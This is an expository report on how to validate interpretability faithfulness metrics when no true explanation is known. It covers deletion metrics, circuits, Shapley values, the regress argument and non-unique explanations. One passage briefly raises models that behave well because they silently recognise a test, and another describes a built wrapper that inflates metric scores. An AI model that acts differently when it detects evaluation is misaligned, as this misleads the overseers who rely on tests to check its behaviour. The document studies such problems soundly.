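# Validating interpretability metrics when the true explanation is unknown

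## Explanations, faithfulness metrics and the testing of metrics

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and why they give the outputs they do. Engineers choose how a network learns but not the algorithm it learns, and nobody can simply read that algorithm off the network's millions or billions of parameters. Researchers therefore build explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave a particular output or how it computes a certain kind of output. An explanation can be anything from a list of important words to a diagram of how the model's components connect.

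A wrong explanation may look as good as a correct one, so researchers use faithfulness metrics to tell them apart. These metrics give an explanation a score meant to reflect how accurately it describes what the model computes. But a metric can also be wrong. Checking it directly would require explanations already known to be correct or incorrect, and researchers are still trying to find those for ordinary models.

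### Four forms of explanation

An input attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, by its importance to the output. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) applied four attribution methods to a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, using the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One method, word omission, deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Another, LIME, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the sentence, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses that model's coefficients as importance scores. The four methods weighted the words differently, and one faithfulness metric ranked LIME's attribution best while another ranked it worst. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,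 Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that attributions indicate which inputs matter, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

A circuit is a part of a network proposed to carry out a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-studied example in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another). The researchers studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct name here is "Mary", and the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Their explanation consists of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining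 name to the output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations, the numbers passing through it at some layer, as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. A hypothetical feature in GPT-2 small might be active wherever a name occurs for the second time, and an explanation of the answer "Mary" would list that feature among the causes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits sparse features in GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind, some of which the model completes correctly and some incorrectly. Researchers should treat the labels with caution because, as Barez and colleagues note, many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

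Some explanations are written as text. These include free-text rationales and chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares both with attributions on one fact-checking case. An attribution for that case could pick out the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A rationale might be that the evidence places Rodney in California, which is in the USA. A chain of thought would go through such steps one at a time and end with the verdict. The written steps may not match the computation that produced the verdict.

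### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does to reach its output. However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found papers that use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call a circuit faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model. This is better treated as one possible metric of faithfulness than as its definition.

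Either property can occur without the other. A complete list of the multiplications in a network would be perfectly faithful but would not convince anyone. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. Pictures can mislead in the same way. An edge detector applied to a photograph produces a map that looks much like the output of several attribution methods for image classifiers, although it makes no use of the classifier. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) include an edge detector as a baseline in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

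Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the evidence for the right answer cannot serve as ground truth either, because a model may give a wrong answer, or reach the right one from unexpected evidence. A faithful explanation should then cite the evidence the model used.

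*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured agreement with people and faithfulness separately, on seven datasets in which annotators had marked the supporting passages. On film reviews, attention weights (the weights a network uses to combine information from different words) matched the human markings better than LIME did, by 0.417 to 0.280 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a metric intended to measure faithfulness, by 0.187 to 0.129. Attention agreed better with the annotators in five of the seven datasets, and LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness in all seven. These scores are evidence that LIME is more faithful than attention only if comprehensiveness does measure faithfulness.

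### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and its companion, sufficiency, both work by deletion. Take the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when one removes the cited words. Sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only the cited words. With m(x) for the probability on input x, and r for the cited words:

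comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness counts in favour of the explanation, and so does a low sufficiency. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes it easy to misread a comparison.)

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is dull and the ending is a mess" a probability of 0.90 for "negative", and an explanation cites "dull" and "mess". Without those two words the probability is 0.40. With only those two words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The explanation appears good on both metrics, because removing the two words lowers the probability substantially and keeping only those words barely changes it.

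Most attribution methods score every word rather than select a set, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. They also score random orderings, because the size of a fall in predicted probability means little on its own. On the film reviews, a random ordering gets a comprehensiveness of 0.058, about a third of LIME's. Wang and colleagues apply a sufficiency test to circuits by knocking out every head outside the proposed circuit and checking whether the remainder still does the task.

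### Assumptions behind the scores

Removing "dull" and "mess" from the review above leaves "The plot is and the ending is a". Nobody writes reviews like that, so the classifier's training data will have contained few or none. The fall to 0.40 may mean that the model relied on those two words, or it may reflect how the model handles broken English. Counting the 0.50 as evidence of faithfulness means assuming that the model behaves normally on damaged inputs. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the data the model was trained on and the data on which people want its behaviour explained.

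*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that raised explanations' comprehensiveness scores without changing the classifier's accuracy on whole inputs. A wrapper around a film-review classifier used a second network to detect whether an input was a whole review, only the words cited by the explanation, or a review without them. The wrapper sent whole reviews to the original classifier, but output full confidence in the predicted class for the cited words alone and zero confidence in it for a review without them. The F1 score on whole reviews stayed at 92.4, while the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Explanations made of random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the methods tested, reached without the wrapper.

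Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a wrapper, so the experiment does not prove that published scores owe much to this effect. It does prove that a model's behaviour on whole inputs barely constrains its scores. One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on damaged texts so that they fall within its training distribution, but Hsia and colleagues object that the score then describes the retrained model rather than the one that needed explaining.

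Deletion tests for attributions also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify without endorsing. If either "dull" or "mess" alone is enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that cites only "dull" will score close to zero on comprehensiveness, even though the model uses the word. Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem inside GPT-2 small. When they knocked out the name mover heads, backup heads that do not normally copy the name started copying it. Measurements on the altered network therefore partly reflected the effects of the knockout, not just how the intact network works.

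Researchers also have to decide what counts as removal. They can delete a word, but they have to replace a pixel with some colour. Tomsett and colleagues tried the dataset average and random colours, and found the metrics sensitive to such details. In the circuit work, setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, and Wang and colleagues instead used its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

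*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) raises a problem that better deletions would not solve. A list of cited words can mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to support it. If the classifier had still given 0.88 to "negative" without "dull" and "mess", comprehensiveness would have been 0.02 and sufficiency would have stayed at 0.05. The explanation would then be false on the first reading and true on the second, even with both scores measured correctly.

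### Testing the metric

Models, explanations and metrics are tested in different ways. Testing a model means comparing its outputs with the right answers, such as whether a review was in fact negative. Testing an explanation means scoring it with a faithfulness metric. Testing a metric, called meta-evaluation, means checking whether explanations with better scores really are more faithful. Even an accurate classifier can come with a false explanation, and even a worthless metric will sometimes give a true explanation a high score. Chan and colleagues' comparison of six metrics is a meta-evaluation. It estimates diagnosticity, their term for the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher.

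People who design psychological tests have long distinguished validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, from reliability, the consistency of its results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies both concepts to metrics, as Tomsett and colleagues had done before. Reliability is necessary for a metric to be valid, but not sufficient.

A metric can be perfectly repeatable even if its scores have no connection with the classifier. For example, a metric could score each explanation by counting the letters in the words it cites. An explanation that cites "dull" and "mess" would score 8 every time, on any computer, regardless of how the classifier used those words.

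It can be hard to spot when a published faithfulness metric partly measures something else. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a faithfulness metric for text. One component draws five questions from the explanation and has the model decide whether the explanation contains the answers. A clear, self-contained explanation should score well on this component whatever the model computed. Another component rewrites the explanation to support a different label, so the total score may still carry some information about the model, but the question component alone looks more like a measure of clarity.

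*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) includes an explicit validation of its metric. Several language-model judges scored 100 explanations for faithfulness and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The metric tracked their scores closely, and the explanations correlated at 0.89 with the model's own chain of thought. The paper calls the metric "valid and reliable" based on these results and a sensitivity analysis. The kappa is good evidence that the judges are consistent, but a shared taste for well-made explanations would produce the same figure. The correlation with the chain of thought supports validity only if the chain of thought is itself faithful.

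Reliability is still worth measuring, because a metric that ranks the same attribution methods in a random order from one image to the next is little use for choosing between them. Researchers can check for this without knowing any true explanations. Tomsett and colleagues write that a true test of validity, by contrast, would need the ground-truth attribution maps, which are what the attribution methods are meant to estimate.

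### What depends on the scores

Developers use faithfulness scores mainly for two purposes, both listed by Chan and colleagues. They compare average scores on a dataset to choose between explanation methods, and they check individual explanations for unfaithfulness, possibly while a system is running. An invalid metric would lead developers to choose the wrong method and accept false explanations. The demands on metrics may also grow if interpretability becomes a way of evaluating models in its own right, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues it could. The paper concedes that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs, yet meets all of its standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability.

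Consumer credit is one practical setting where faithfulness matters. A US lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, developed by researchers at Wells Fargo, that uses attribution to produce these reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and reports the largest contributions. If the attribution is unfaithful, an applicant may spend a year trying to fix something that played no part in the rejection, and a lender could disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. An auditor who relies on a faithfulness metric to detect such errors needs a reason to trust the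 metric.

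## The regress argument

The need for ground truth, which Tomsett and colleagues pointed out for attribution maps, leads to a general argument that nobody can validate a faithfulness metric. It has four premises:

1. People should trust an explanation of a model only if a valid metric finds it faithful.
2. A metric counts as valid only if someone has shown that it ranks explanations by their true faithfulness.
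3. Showing this requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known.
4. For a real model, people can know how faithful an explanation is only through a method or metric that they already trust.

A real model here means one trained for ordinary use, not built for a test. Suppose a laboratory wants to validate comprehensiveness. It needs some explanations that it already knows to be faithful or unfaithful (premises 2 and 3), and those must come from another method or metric that it trusts (premise 4). But that other method needed the same kind of validation, with explanations from yet another source (premises 1 and 2). So no one could have reason to trust any metric first.

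Researchers have stated parts of this argument separately. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) comes close to premise 4 by stating that the true mechanism of a model trained on natural data is rarely available, and that uncovering it is arguably the purpose of interpretability. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) come closest to stating the full argument with the "Challenge of Unverifiability" they describe in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. A metric's score depends on an explanation, which depends on a model. Anyone can check the model's predictions against the right answers, but nobody has right answers for the explanations, so nobody can verify a score computed from them. Like Tomsett and colleagues, Hedström et al. conclude that researchers can study a metric's reliability without ground truth, but not its validity.

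Relying on people's judgement does not get around premise 4, because a model may not use the evidence that people expect, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. Experts who study a model's internals are a better source, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that the expert explanations used as a reference for automated ones can be subjective or incomplete.

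### Three endings and the problem of the criterion

Arguments of this form date back to antiquity. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic, argued that people who disagree about what is true need a criterion to settle the matter, and then a reason to accept that criterion. The demand for reasons has three possible outcomes. It can go on forever, with each metric validated by an earlier one. It can go in a circle, with metric A used to validate metric B and B used to validate A. Or it can stop at an unsupported assumption, as when a research community simply adopts deletion as the standard.

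In the twentieth century the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated this problem of the criterion as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? Answering either seems to require an answer to the other. One can start from particular cases of knowledge and work out a method from them, or start from a method and use it to sort the cases. Chisholm preferred to start from cases, and admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic. In interpretability research, those who test metrics on known explanations likewise start from cases, while those who derive metrics from axioms start from a method.

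### One explanation method as the judge of another

Validation is most plainly circular when researchers use one attribution method as the ground truth for another. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists many papers that do this. The usual reference is SHAP, which estimates the Shapley values described below. For image classifiers, it is often occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how the output changes. The catalogue warns that such comparisons may pass on biases that both methods share, and so provide little evidence that either is correct.

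Deletion metrics can contain the same circularity, less visibly. If an explanation cites one word, w, its comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without w), which is also the score that the word omission method gives to w. The word that word omission picks must therefore get the highest comprehensiveness of any one-word explanation, whatever the model is doing. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods rather than faithfulness.

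An experiment on a film-review classifier supported this. It tested word omission, Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE, which scores a stretch of text by replacing the rest with padding. The experiment then varied the edit inside the metric. A higher score counts as better in every column.

| Attribution method | Metric deletes top words | Metric replaces top words | Metric pads unimportant words |
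|---|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method wins under the edit that most resembles its own. Ju and colleagues overstate the point slightly, because the fall in probability after a deletion is a fact about the model. But the table shows that the choice of edit can decide which method wins, and the experiment does not establish which edit is right. Researchers also have an incentive to choose a favourable one. Wang and Wang (2022) observe in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that many metrics began as by-products of a new explanation method, in papers that used them to show the method's advantages.

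SHAP is used as a reference because of its mathematics. It is based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. For a model, the players are the input features, and v(S) is the payoff when only the features in the set S are known. The value of feature i is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all orderings of the features, where S is the set of features that come before i. This is the only division that satisfies three axioms: features that contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never contributes gets nothing, and a feature's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game.

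Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that these axioms do not make Shapley values a good measure of importance. One of their objections concerns duplicate features. Suppose that knowing an applicant's income raises a credit score by 0.3, knowing their debt raises it by 0.4, and knowing both raises it by 1.0. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives income 0.45 and debt 0.55. If a third feature repeats the debt figure in another currency, and the method can infer each debt figure from the other, income gets 0.50 and the two debt features get 0.25 each. Income now ranks above each debt feature, although the model's output for every real applicant has not changed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, exact Shapley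 values even rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

A common version of SHAP avoids inferring one feature from another, but it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together in real data. Deletion metrics also run the model on unnatural inputs. If a model behaves oddly on such inputs, SHAP and a deletion metric can agree closely and both be wrong about how the model normally behaves.

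The practice has spread to explanations in text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder to evaluate a chain of thought. They find the features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, remove those features, and measure how much the answer's probability falls. As a control, they remove the same number of other features chosen at random, which has almost no effect. This is good evidence that the shared features matter to the answer, but the control cannot show whether those features correctly describe the model's concepts.

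### Which premise each way out rejects

To escape the regress, researchers have challenged each of its premises. Some deny premise 1 and say that an explanation can be trusted because it helps people do something. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) proposes validating automated metrics as proxies for performance on a specific task with human decision-makers. Task performance can be observed, unlike the standard it replaces, but an unfaithful explanation might also improve it.

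One way to reject premise 2 is to use axioms. If we can state the conditions a faithful explanation must satisfy, we can prove that a metric is valid without a set of ranked examples. A definition can also replace the examples. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) defines a good explanation as one that correctly identifies the features most predictive of the model's outputs. But the axioms or definition must then be justified, and axioms may not single out one explanation. In the credit example, both rankings of income and debt satisfy the Shapley axioms.

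Premise 3 requires explanations of known faithfulness, but negative controls only require explanations known to be bad. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, follow Chan and colleagues in assuming that a random attribution is very likely less faithful than one from a real method. A metric that often scores the random attribution higher is therefore suspect. A metric that passes this test may still be unable to tell a good explanation from a mediocre one.

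Other researchers accept premise 3 and satisfy it using substitutes, which are models or data they build so that the mechanism is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that the features that determined the labels in the data may differ from the features that influence the model's predictions, and only the latter are ground truth for faithfulness. Even with the right ground truth, researchers still have to argue that a metric that works on the substitute also works on real models.

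Premise 4 fails when developers plant a fact or habit in a trained model, because they then know part of the true explanation without using a metric to find it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, in which other researchers edited models to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains of thought.

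Those who defend validating metrics by their agreement with each other reject none of the four premises and accept that the validation is circular. They hope that metrics with different weaknesses would rarely agree on a wrong answer. That hope depends on the metrics being independent, which the examples of SHAP and word omission give reason to doubt.

### Thermometers without a prior standard

This argument would prove too much if it also ruled out measurements that people now make every day. The history of two instruments helps test whether it does. Hasok Chang and Harry Collins, who studied these instruments, were writing about physics, and the analogies to faithfulness metrics are this report's own.

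Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes the history of the thermometer in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer reads correctly between its fixed points only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing this would mean plotting mercury's volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test types of thermometer without already having one he trusted. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other when they differed only in ways that should not matter, a test known as comparability. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, even though they shared the same fixed points. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air. The test gave him a reason to reject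 mercury, though it did not prove that air thermometers give the true temperature.

By the same standard, deletion metrics do badly. Deleting a word and replacing it should be two ways of measuring the same thing, yet in the experiment by Ju and colleagues they ranked different attribution methods first. Comparability is also not enough, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would always agree with its copies, as would a metric that counts the letters in the cited words. Hedström and colleagues therefore test whether a metric holds steady under minor changes to the input or the model, and whether it reacts when the experimenter disrupts them, for example by randomising the model.

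Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they have no proof for, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The first standard for temperature was the sense of touch. People trusted early instruments because the readings mostly agreed with touch, and later trusted them over touch when lukewarm water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. If this account is right, premise 4 is too strong, because provisional trust in a rough standard is enough to begin.

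Faithfulness metrics have a similar history in one respect. Manna and Sett (2024) note in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* that new measures are developed by addressing the known faults of earlier ones. But fixing faults produces a good measure only if the early measures were roughly right. Touch and early thermometers agreed about most everyday cases. By contrast, in an example from Hedström and colleagues, one faithfulness metric ranks a simple gradient-based attribution first of three and another ranks it last.

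### Gravitational waves and the experimenters' regress

In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, which were supposed to ring when a wave passed. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, saw a circular problem in the dispute and called it the experimenters' regress. Physicists had to know whether a detector gave the right result to know whether it was good. The right result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out.

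Weber's critics tried to break the regress by calibration. They fed artificial pulses into the detectors and compared how well different set-ups picked them up. Collins objected that this assumes the artificial pulses resemble real gravitational waves, and whether they did was one of the things nobody knew. Researchers who test a metric on a model built with a known mechanism similarly assume that it resembles the trained models they want to explain.

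Collins concluded that experiments alone had not settled the matter. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, disagreed, and pointed to specific errors that the critics had found. Weber had reported signals that coincided with those at another laboratory, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the two recordings were actually hours apart. Franklin has the stronger argument here. One can find a time-zone error without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, just as one can discover that a metric favours random words without knowing the true explanation. Finding such errors was enough to discredit Weber's claim, but it could not show that any other detector worked. The first accepted detection came only in 2015, with a different, far more sensitive kind of instrument.

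### What is different about neural networks

Interpretability researchers with full access to a model are better placed than physicists in the 1970s, who could not look up the right answer or send a gravitational wave through a detector on demand. Ju and colleagues point out that a network's calculation is visible but too complicated for people to understand. If a classifier just adds 2 points for "dull" and 1 for "mess", anyone can read off how it works, and premise 4 is false for that model. In a large network the complete calculation is just as available, but it is too long to serve as an explanation, so someone has to summarise it, and more than one summary may fit.

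Researchers can also repeat any intervention on an identical copy of the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this with prompts in *Would this change your answer?*. The language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the two parameters to a and b, it did so in 1 of 30. This showed that the names mattered without using a faithfulness metric. The researchers treat only the measured outcomes as ground truth, and expect many of the accompanying written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete. The explanations are also claims about behaviour, and a change in behaviour can have more than one internal cause.

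Some questions have no such experiment. For example, developers may want to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so, and there may be no clean edit to the prompt that would settle this. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used interpretability tools for such questions in its published safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, and mostly hedged about how far to trust the results. They propose testing the tools on questions of the same form that can be answered by rerunning the model with an edited prompt. Success on those questions would be some reason to trust the tools elsewhere, but only to the extent that the causes people can check by editing a prompt overlap with those they use the tools to find.

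## What a true explanation of a model would be

It is unclear what the true explanation of a real model would consist of, although the regress argument depends on the assumption that one exists and is hard to find. The weights and activations record the whole calculation, but an explanation has to leave most of it out. Two people could leave out different parts and both describe the model accurately.

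In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards researchers apply to circuits are strict enough to allow only one explanation. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the neurons that carry out each step. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they simplify the network in the same way but give different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different neurons.

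### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Their main example computes XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. One natural algorithm would compute "A or B" and "A and B", then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

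Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. They can judge the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit on its own gives a different output from the whole network. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the XOR network and found 85 with an error of zero. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits, and accepted an assignment as an interpretation if the gates' values were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable interpretations each.

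Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for it. They usually measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose they claim that a certain neuron stores "A or B". To test this, they run the network on A = 0, B = 1 and record the neuron's activation, then run it on A = 0, B = 0 with the recorded activation copied in. In the algorithm, changing "A or B" from 0 to 1 while "A and B" stays at 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change too. IIA is the fraction of such swaps, over all 16 pairs of inputs, after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

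So the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm and the algorithm's location were all non-unique. The two searches produced 45,702 explanations of a network with nine neurons, including its inputs and output.

Many of these explanations differ very little. In another XOR network, one circuit has 24 interpretations. In one of them, the output neuron reverses the value of p, a neuron in the layer below. In another, it outputs 1 only when p is 0 and p's neighbour q is 1. The two interpretations disagree only when p and q are both 0, which no input produces. An experimenter could force that combination by overwriting activations, but this would put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Deleting words from a review has the same problem.

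The researchers also listed 56 formulas for XOR and found that four aligned perfectly with this second network. The four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in whether a neuron's value stands for a statement or its negation. A stricter count would treat each pair as one algorithm, but that still leaves two, and each can be located in more than one place in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Spare capacity may be part of the cause, because networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer explanations. However, the decline stopped at about four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, but they also have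 far more neurons.

### When a metric is right to pass both

Each of the 85 circuits reproduces the XOR network's output on every input. If that is what faithfulness means, a metric is right to give them all a perfect score, even if they are incompatible. A meta-evaluation that took one of them as the ground truth would then count correct scores as errors. Diagnosticity has the same limitation because it is defined only for pairs in which one explanation is more faithful than the other.

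Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. One is to accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the model, which amounts to giving up the search for a single true explanation. The other is to tighten the criteria. They argue that preferring the smallest circuit would not be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out, or in combining several kinds of evidence. They do not show that either approach would leave only one explanation. They also note that physicists have long accepted two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different entities and make identical predictions.

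### Several circuits in one language model

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but finding two good ones for the same task is enough to disprove uniqueness. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They found a set of connections that performs the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. Both sets chose the correct name every time. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share only 96.

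Whether the intact model uses both sets is less certain. When the researchers removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of guessing between two names. More than nine-tenths of the second set was still in place, and the full second set had scored 100% on its own. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second set works only while the rest of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the second set shows what GPT-2 can be cut down to rather than how it normally completes the sentence. Particular connections seem unlikely to be indispensable, because Chen and colleagues report a solution with just three connections and could still find good alternatives after ruling out any one of them.

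Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found alternatives on a smaller scale by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in three small language models. The questions took two steps to answer. One about *The Lion King* had Simba as the intermediate answer and Scar as the final one. Copying in the neurons' activations from a question about the film's main character often made a model prefer Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 neurons' activations had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce it alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident of the right answer before the change, and in 4 of 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

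Different circuits may still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. If that were true in general, the ground truth could be a function that many circuits share. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own circuits were not interchangeable. Circuits also vary with the level of detail. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent within a task but similar across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent within it.

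### Faithful to which claim

Shanklin and colleagues come to a similar problem from the side of attributions and lists of cited words. They argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and the list "dull, mess" does not make one. Each metric supplies the missing claim through three choices:

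- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs on which to run the model.
- **Assessment:** the response that counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** the way to combine the assessments into one score.

The faithfulness of an explanation e is 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], where ω is a comparison chosen by the rule ν, ℓ is the assessment of that comparison, and 𝒜 aggregates the assessments. Both ν and ℓ can depend on e. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each compare the full input with a shortened one and assess how far the predicted probability falls. A large fall counts for the explanation in comprehensiveness and against it in sufficiency.

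A third metric, infidelity, tests how well an attribution's scores predict the effects of many different changes to the input. Suppose an attribution gives "dull" 0.30 and "mess" 0.20. Deleting both words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, a drop of 0.50, which matches the sum of their scores. If deleting "dull" alone lowers the probability only to 0.80, the drop is 0.10 instead of the predicted 0.30, an error of 0.20. Infidelity averages the squares of such errors across all the changes tested. The comprehensiveness of the two words is still 0.50, because it depends only on the drop when both are deleted. Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight metrics from these three components without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

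Shanklin and colleagues think metrics disagree mainly because they test different claims, and better measurement would not remove that difference. If the metrics instead measured the same quantity with different errors, as two thermometers do, researchers could hope to settle the disagreement by validation. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a deeper dispute, over what makes an explanation accurate at all, but argue that the metrics they rebuilt all use the model's behaviour as the standard.

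Their example of credit denials shows why the choice matters. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the score, but misleading if it means the changes that would help the applicant most. US rules do not specify how to divide a joint effect.

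On this view, a list of reasons could be read as any of several claims, and each claim has its own ground truth. People have to choose the claim based on what the explanation is for. Once they have chosen, the explanation is right or wrong as a matter of fact.

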